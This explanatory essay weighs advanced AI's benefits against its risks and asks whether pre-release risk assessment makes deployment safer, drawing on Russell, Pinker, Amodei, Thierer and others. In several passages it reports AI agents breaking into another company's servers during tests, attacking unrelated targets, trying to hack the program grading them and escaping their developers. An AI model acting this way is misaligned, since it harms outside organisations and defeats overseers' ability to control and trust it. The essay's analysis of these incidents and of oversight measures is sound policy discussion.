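# The risks and benefits of advanced AI, and whether assessing risks first makes deployment safer

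## What is being weighed, and how the dispute reached its present form

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, and the stronger systems developers expect to follow. A single system can write software, answer medical questions and work for hours as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer without a person directing each step. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the same essay, he warned of losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

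Many people in the dispute accept some version of both the risks and the benefits. They disagree about whether looking for a system's dangers in the weeks or months before its release secures the benefits or only delays them. An upfront risk assessment is a structured search for a system's possible harms that a developer makes before release and that can change the decision to release. If a company will release its model on a set date whatever the testers find, their work is documentation rather than a risk assessment in this sense.

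### Hazard, risk and what people propose to slow

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. A risk is the chance of that harm multiplied by its size. A model that can break into hospital computer networks is a hazard wherever it runs, but the risk is small on an isolated machine with three users and much larger on the open internet with no filter.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 100 deaths on average, the same as a certainty of 100. That calculation is easy, but the numbers that go into it are hard to find. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press survey of the forecasts, found no widely accepted estimate of how soon an AI catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human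 extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced systems, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The second figure cannot logically be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. These are informed guesses, and they change with the wording of the question. The difference is large, since in a world of eight billion people, five percentage points of extinction risk come to 400 million deaths on average.

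Forecasts of benefit are no firmer, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the chance that AI cures most diseases by 2036. Some people also object to multiplying a harm by its probability when the harm could never be undone or compensated for, because an average lets gains elsewhere offset a loss, and nobody would be left to gain after human extinction.

Deployment means making a system available for use, whether inside a company, to selected users or to everyone. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using it, which can be much later. A hospital may pay for a diagnostic model for a year before any doctor there uses it.

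People use the phrase "slowing AI down" for two different proposals. One is to slow development, for example by having a government limit how fast companies build stronger models, while everyone can go on using the models that already exist. The other is to slow adoption, as when a health service forbids its doctors to use an existing model but laboratories keep building new ones. Listing what today's models do for patients therefore doesn't answer a call for a pause (a temporary stop to the development of stronger systems), because a pause would leave those models in use. A stronger reply is that the cures Amodei hopes for would presumably need better models than today's, so slowing development would mean losing some benefits because those models arrived later than they could have. Amodei himself argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that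 safety work can keep up.

A third option, between these two, is to finish a model but not release it. This protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but does less to control what the model might do inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a group of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

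### How a company assesses a model

Frontier companies, the few that build the most capable AI models, differ in the details of their assessments but carry them out in roughly the same order, for example when they assess the danger of biological weapons.

Staff begin by listing the ways the model could do harm and who would have to act for the harm to happen. In biology, a common worry is a person with bad intentions and some laboratory training who lacks the know-how to make a pathogen. The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. For this danger, the threshold might be that the model gives such a person substantial help that a search engine would not. Setting it before testing matters because a team that has spent a year on a model and has a launch date can easily find reasons to raise the threshold once it has seen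 the score.

Testers then give the model specialist exam questions and hire experts to try to get dangerous instructions out of it. Sometimes they run a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. They may also test a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, since a determined user may get around the refusals.

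If the model crosses the threshold, the company chooses safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of a harm, such as a filter on certain questions, a limit on who gets access, or monitoring. Veiga reported that Anthropic put stronger safeguards into its latest models to restrict biological research that could be used to make weapons. Such filters can also block legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask very similar questions.

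Executives then decide whether and how to release the system. In a staged release, the company gives the system to a few users first and to more as evidence and safeguards improve. It continues monitoring after release. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Companies can add what they find through monitoring to the list of harms for the next model.

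The company that hopes to sell the model makes many of these choices itself. This is why Amodei's plan includes giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.

### Two ways to be wrong

After an assessment, a company either releases the system or holds it back, and the system either is or is not too dangerous to release. This gives four possible outcomes, each shown here with an invented example.

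| | The system is safe enough | The system is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The company releases it** | Sound release: a tutoring model reaches schools, and pupils learn more | Missed danger: testers overlook a model's skill at attacking power grids, and a criminal group finds it |
| **The company holds it back** | False alarm: a model that would have sped up the search for new antibiotics waits two years over a danger it never posed | Sound restraint: a model that could guide a novice to a working pathogen stays inside until a filter works |

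A missed danger is a dangerous system released because someone judged it safe, and a false alarm is a safe and useful system held back because someone judged it dangerous. A company can reduce both errors only with a better test; with a test of given quality, it can reduce one only by increasing the other. For example, if it lowers the threshold for holding a model back, it misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Much of the quarrel over caution is about how good the tests are and which error does more harm.

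The victims of a false alarm are hard to identify. When a dangerous system does damage, there are injured people, a date and a company to sue, whereas people who die because a useful system arrived late are recorded only as having died of their disease. The loss occasionally becomes visible when a cure arrives soon afterwards, as it did for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model is never released, there is no such date from which to measure the loss. Holding a system back also removes the most direct way of finding out that it was harmless.

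This asymmetry pushes regulators towards caution, since the public will blame officials for harm they let through and seldom for a benefit that never came. But the people saved by a sound restraint are invisible too, so the precaution looks like a waste. Inside a company the pressure may well run the other way, because the company itself loses money from delay, while much of the damage from a missed danger would fall on strangers. Large sums are at stake. In September 2026, by Nolan's account, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

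Real cases are hard to place in the table even afterwards. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. The model was out by early September. We can't tell whether the slowdown prevented attacks or only kept customers waiting without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released Astra earlier.

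### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing makes both errors harder to avoid. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can change a young technology cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects, which appear only after extensive development and wide use. By then, factories, jobs, habits and laws have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

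Both halves fit AI. The shortage of knowledge is why Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries him. On control, Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a September 2026 panel discussion, describes a technology already spreading through scientific research, workplaces, health care and education, while competition between companies and between the United States and China makes a simple pause hard to imagine. There may be a good moment to act between too early and too late, but nobody has a reliable way to recognise it, and it will be shorter the faster capabilities grow.

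Some people conclude from the dilemma that society should control a technology while it still can, before the evidence is complete. But Collingridge himself preferred what he called intelligent trial and error, which involves taking small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and finding mistakes quickly while limiting the damage they do. His advice depends on mistakes being survivable, and people disagree about whether that holds for advanced AI.

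### From the pause letter to September 2026

The dispute became public in its present form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Later that year, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. They called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies continued developing AI systems after both appeals.

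Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI with public farewells in one week of February 2026. The International AI Safety Report of the same year, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not yet at a level that would make one possible. Break-ins by AI models followed in July. Anthropic disclosed, within days of a similar report by OpenAI, that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. That month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development.

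On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social platform X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but raced anyway, believing no rival would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have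 a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Anthropic had also removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he resigned two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which suggests that his warning was sincere rather than salesmanship. His estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade, also 10%, is still a judgement of the same kind as the survey answers, though he had watched the models improve at close range.

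Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk agreed the same day that the industry should slow its advance. Others saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. The next day President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

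Four positions recur in these exchanges. One camp holds that finding dangers early makes beneficial use possible, because developers can fix them before anyone depends on the system. Critics of caution answer that delay and alarm also do harm, because sick people wait longer for treatment and power gathers in the few companies that can afford to comply with the rules. A more experimental camp trusts forecasts of either kind less. It would release systems in steps, learn from their use and build resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a harm, recover and learn from it. Those who would hold back want the burden of proof to rest on developers to show that a stronger system is safe before going ahead.

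## The case that assessing risks early makes beneficial use possible

Most people who want developers to look for dangers before release also want the benefits the technology could bring. Their argument starts from that desire and has four premises.

1. Advanced AI could bring large benefits, and companies will go on building it because of them.
2. Some systems will have faults serious enough to wipe out those benefits, either through the harm itself or because the public then turns against the technology.
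3. Developers can find a good share of these faults before release, and can then repair the system, restrict it or hold it back.
4. The search costs less than the harm it prevents, even counting what people lose while they wait.

Anyone who accepts all four premises and wants the benefits should want an upfront risk assessment. The last two depend on quantities, such as how many faults testers find and how many months testing takes, so the argument can hold for one model and fail for another.

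### Russell, Pinker and the nuclear engineers

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He was answering people who treated talk of risk as hostility to AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the medical errors and car accidents AI could prevent. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell replied that they had it backwards and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He argued that without potential benefits nobody would pay for AI research, so there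 would be no danger to discuss, and that if developers fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits.

His evidence was nuclear power, whose growth slowed sharply after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But "no benefits" is too strong as a general rule. Fossil fuels have done enormous damage, yet people still burn them and benefit from the energy. The public seems readier to abandon a technology after a sudden disaster than after slow harm that nobody can trace to one power station. The second premise should therefore be narrowed to say that uncontrolled risk destroys the benefits when the harm is visible enough to provoke a ban, or so large that few people are left to benefit.

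Russell also argued that it isn't too soon to worry about AI. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody knows how long one would take to build. This is a good reason to begin safety research early, but a company can't use it to decide whether to hold back a model it has just finished.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had argued that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies would deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (June 2020), Pinker said he wanted engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. He objected to extinction scenarios, such as an AI that is told to cure cancer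 and gives everyone tumours so that it can experiment on them. He said these scenarios require designers foolish enough to give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure, and a machine too stupid to be called intelligent.

Pinker also thought that worrying about AI risk did damage because it used up attention that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war needed more. He asked whether we should also guard against the evolution of killer gerbils, if a tiny chance of extinction is enough to justify any expense. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea.

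Both men cited nuclear power as a large benefit the world had lost, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Russell blamed the industry for giving too little attention to risk. Pinker blamed the public for overreacting. By his account, Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number of people who die every day from burning fossil fuels. If Pinker is right that people overreact to accidents, preventing the first accident is even more valuable than Russell supposed. However, vivid warnings may frighten people even without an accident, which is a problem for Russell's side.

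Russell doubted that testing would be enough. Intel had run billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic, and an AI system's effects on the world are far harder to check than arithmetic. He proposed changing the design so that a system would be uncertain about what people want and behave accordingly. For him, assessing risks early meant studying how a whole type of system could fail while engineers could still choose another. His argument gives less direct support to examining a system in the weeks before launch, which is a much narrower task.

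Events in 2026 have weakened the case for Pinker's confidence in ordinary engineering. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity test. Russell said in 2020 that he did not find destruction by AI particularly plausible, partly because there would probably be early warnings, after which people would fix the problem or restrict further development. There have now been such warnings, but most restrictions are still only proposals.

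### Cheaper repairs, public consent and earned trust

Supporters of early assessment tend not to distinguish between three ways it could make benefits possible. One is that faults are easier to fix before anyone has built on them. OpenAI could presumably have dealt with the message board in the first week by closing it, but by July there was reason to doubt every model that had trained with access to it. Finding faults early matters less for minor faults in a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change that model overnight. It matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies.

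Avoiding a disaster also preserves public consent. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz, demanding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development. Anthropic and Meta had reported escapes by their own models. The letter is far from a ban, but it followed an incident with no victims, and each company now has a stake in how carefully its rivals test.

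People can also safely do more with a system once they know its weaknesses. For example, a hospital that knows how often a model misreads chest scans, and for which patients, could let the model decide which scans a doctor sees first. Without those figures, the hospital would need a doctor to recheck every scan, which would give up most of the time saved. This works only if the hospital can see the test results and has reason to believe them. A company that tests in secret may fix problems cheaply and avoid a disaster, but it gives customers no reason to rely on the model more.

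### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In his September essay, Amodei applied the same reasoning to the overall speed of AI development. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Studying the alignment of that year's models, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Some of this work could not begin until there were suitable models to study, unlike the defence against Russell's asteroid.

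Two developments changed his mind. By his account, progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The other development was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation to support this.

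His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would take in outside "embedded evaluators" to check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning with agreements in everyone's interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The evaluators matter to the other two steps because no company will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

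Some of the support came from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Days before the essay appeared, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the employees' letter in July, suggested using the time gained by slowing down to develop better methods of seeing what happens inside a model, give outside auditors practice, and find stronger ways of controlling systems that misbehave. But his support evidently had much less to do with AI's benefits. He disliked the letter's talk of realising AI's potential, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, and said the pressing reason to slow down was to stop AI killing a lot of people.

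Others, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that the plan gave Beijing an advantage. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to offer a mutual one and be ready to back the offer with threats. This objection is hard for Amodei to avoid because he wants both to cooperate with China on safety and to keep restricting its access to advanced chips.

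Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that careful developers and governments can make the risks very small, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for a superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, the third premise fails for the systems that worry people most.

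### What a test is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a company has finished a model. If the model is safe, releasing it brings a benefit *B*; if it is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss *L*. The chance that it is dangerous is *p*. The average value of releasing it untested is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Now add a test that catches a dangerous system with probability *s* and raises a false alarm on a safe one at rate *f*. It costs *c*, delay included, and the company never releases a system that the test flags. The average value becomes

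(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L* − *c*.

If untested release would have been worthwhile, the test pays when the second figure is larger than the first, which comes down to

*psL* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*.

The left side is the loss the test prevents, and the right side is the benefits lost to false alarms plus the cost of testing.

In an example with invented numbers, *p* = 2%, *s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1, *c* = 0.05*B* and *L* = 20*B*. Out of 1,000 systems, 20 are dangerous. The test catches 14 of them and misses 6, and it also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Seven out of every eight systems the company holds back are therefore harmless, but testing still raises the average value per system from 0.58*B* to 0.712*B*, because each of the 14 would have destroyed twenty times what a safe system brings. If the test catches only 30% of dangerous systems, the average value is 0.552*B*, which is lower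 than without testing. The test has to catch 37% of them to break even.

| Average value per system | Release without a test | Release after a test that catches 70% | Release after a test that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20*B* | 0.58*B* | 0.712*B* | 0.552*B* |
| Loss of 100*B* | −1.02*B* | 0.232*B* | −0.568*B* |

With a loss of 100*B*, releasing the system untested is worse than not releasing it, which is worth zero. Releasing whatever passes the better test is worth 0.232*B*. The better test therefore makes beneficial use possible, since a sensible company would release nothing with no test or with only the weaker one.

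The assumption that flagged systems stay unreleased understates the value of testing. If the company could repair every flagged system at no extra cost, the better test would be worth 0.824*B* in the first row. Other omissions overstate the value of testing. Holding a dangerous model back prevents little harm if a rival releases a similar one a month later, and testing can itself do harm, as it did at Hugging Face. Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *L* for a frontier model. The true value of *s* is also unknown, because testers seldom learn how many dangers they missed.

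A weak test may also do harm, beyond wasting money, if people trust its result too much. In the example, a pass on the 30% test lowers the chance of danger only from 2% to about 1.6%, while a pass on the 70% test lowers it to about 0.7%. Suppose customers take a pass as proof of safety and connect the model to payment systems and hospital wards, where a failure would do more damage. If this raises the loss above 42*B* with no gain in benefit, then even with the better test, the company would have done better to release the model untested to warier customers. A pass is therefore of little use to a customer without an estimate of how often the test misses danger.

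### Whether companies can judge themselves

The calculation also depends on who is making it. If a company keeps the whole benefit but expects to pay for only a fifth of any disaster, it counts a loss of 20*B* as 4*B*, and it no longer gains by running the 70% test. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with safety laws. This would bring the company's calculation closer to everyone else's, except for disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

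The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the conflict of interest his main criticism of Amodei. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says it has not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron before its collapse. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who sits in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for one.

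Amodei concedes part of this. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) reports that in June he also called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block unsafe releases. Karpf answers that Amodei favours rules that would make competitors do what Anthropic already does.

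There is now a little evidence on how embedded evaluation works. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work, and said that evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Nolan had reported in September that they would be free to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used this power to remove most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of that evidence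 had more than one plausible interpretation. It could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what kind of material was missing.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement shows more independence than Karpf's comparison with Enron's auditor would suggest. It also supports his point about force, because METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to hold a model back.

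## The case that caution and talk of risk do harm of their own

Some people oppose giving METR, or anyone else, the power to hold back a model. They argue that people who die waiting for a useful system are as much victims as people killed by a dangerous one, so anyone who wants to delay a release should first have to show good reason. They also think frightening talk about a technology leads governments to restrict things that were never dangerous.

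### Putting the burden of proof on the cautious

The philosopher Max More turned this view into a set of rules after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. He was responding to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before the threat is proven. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that whoever proposes a restriction should bear the burden of proof.

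In a later version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he listed ten component principles. He argued that decision makers should count the opportunities a restriction destroys as fully as a technology's direct effects. They should treat natural risks, such as disease, on the same basis as technological ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider a restriction only if the harm is reasonably likely and severe, and should review it later in case conditions have changed.

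More also wanted forecasters to disclose their methods and submit to review panels, so his principle readily allows an upfront risk assessment. It is less useful for deciding how to act on the results. He told decision makers to put more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, and irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones. Human extinction from AI is highly uncertain and completely irreversible, so the two instructions conflict. More's solution is to choose the measure with the highest expected value, but calculating that requires probabilities nobody has.

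Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called a similar idea "permissionless innovation." In *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), he defined it as letting people experiment with new technologies by default and dealing with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In a later talk, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), he conceded that neither his side nor the precautionary side had agreed on what counts as harm.

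Thierer allows exceptions, such as restrictions on uranium and bazookas. In the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, he wrote that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Losing control of advanced AI could well be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is over whether it is highly probable and immediate. Thierer seems to require all five conditions. If so, a 10% chance of human extinction would not justify a rule, because 10% isn't highly probable, even though the expected toll would be 800 million deaths.

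He argues that a "technopanic" usually fades but can do damage while it lasts, because politicians pass sweeping controls and people overlook serious risks while focusing on an imaginary one. Warnings about AI might also deter people from using existing models that could help them.

### Andreessen's manifesto and Castro's reply to the slowdown calls

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He argued that any slowdown would therefore cause deaths, and called preventable deaths that result from stopping AI "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* replied that he was attacking a straw man, since most critics of the industry like technology well enough.

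A more serious problem is that Andreessen counts only the harm done by false alarms. If blocking a life-saving system is murder, releasing one that kills people must be at least as bad, and he gives no way to tell in advance which kind a company has built. How long it is worth waiting also depends on how quickly the danger falls during the wait, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model.

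Daniel Castro makes a more careful version of this argument. He published *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* with the Center for Data Innovation on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Castro accepts that people can use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and he wants serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability, but he opposes slowing the technology down because of extinction forecasts. He took the same position the previous December, when ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarised his case for monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of banning research. Castro could therefore support an upfront risk assessment of a particular model, as long as nobody used it to justify a general slowdown.

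### What existing systems can already do

Medicine offers one of the clearest measurements of the benefits at stake. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The researchers turned published cases into simulations in which the system or a doctor asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis.

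Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

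The comparison is fairer than the one Microsoft published a year earlier. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the company had barred the 21 doctors in that earlier test from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and that they got 19.9% right. The new figures suggest that books and searches close 14 points of a 61-point gap. However, 박 credits TechCrunch with the objection that real hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or to several doctors working together. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

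MAI-DxO gets its answers from a frontier general model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes how one model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses up to three tests per round, and the third argues against the diagnosis the others are starting to favor. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the work.

One patient in the study had been falling for months, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for nerve problems and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

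The gains in hurricane forecasting come from a specialised system, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which only predicts where storms will go and how strong they will become. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it alongside other models, and it did well in the 2025 season. Better forecasts matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to evacuate, but they don't save lives by themselves.

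A pause starting tomorrow would not take away either system. A limit on training general-purpose models need not affect a weather model, and MAI-DxO can keep using the general models that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

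A pause in 2022 would have been different, because the general models behind MAI-DxO did not exist yet. A long halt then would have deprived patients of whatever good the system goes on to do. This is probably the best evidence for Andreessen's side, but it doesn't show how much good the next model would do. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO had already scored 85.5% (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*), so a year of progress in general models did not raise the headline score. However, Microsoft may have run the two versions differently, and a system that scores above 80% has little room left to improve on this test. A stronger model might also do something else, such as design a new drug, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure how likely that is.

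The next step for MAI-DxO is a study with real patients, which Microsoft has arranged at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study also delays use of the system, but a hospital that skipped it would not know whether the 83% result in simulation holds on a ward.

### The people lost from view

Thierer takhis idea of hidden losses from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, and his own example is the early internet. The American authorities did not allow commercial use of the internet until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending email for profit over its forerunner, ARPAnet, was illegal. Nobody in 1985 could have said what the rule was preventing. After the authorities dropped the rule, online shops and search engines appeared within a few years.

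Some of that growth surely came from cheaper computers and the invention of the web, so the ban can't account for all of it. The officials were also trying to keep a research network for research, not looking for dangers. But the example shows how a restriction can seem harmless for years because nobody has seen what would have happened without it.

Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that a technology's creators capture only about 2% of its value, while everyone else gets the other 98%. If so, the public would bear most of the loss when a technology is held back, and a company's self-interest could make it too cautious, rather than too careless as people usually fear.

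In the invented example from the last section, 2% of systems were dangerous, each dangerous one caused a loss of 20*B*, and releasing a system untested was worth 0.58*B* on average to society. A company that collects 2% of the benefit and pays for a fifth of the damage would expect to lose about 0.06*B*, so it would not release the system. It would expect to gain if it had to pay for less than about 5% of the damage. That seems likely for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt the company long before it had paid in full. Nordhaus's figure is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about excessive caution when the possible harms are small and can be compensated than when they could be enormous.

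### Extinction odds and the disasters that never came

Castro mainly criticizes Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. Castro points out that no AI system has ever been an autonomous, self-improving agent that aims to eliminate humans. There is no record from which to calculate a frequency, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction.

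All of that is true, but it doesn't mean the probability is low. We could never have a record of human extinction, because no one would survive to write it. The lack of data undermines a confident "almost zero" as much as it undermines Hubinger's 10%. And if Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, any single percentage also includes a guess about how people will behave.

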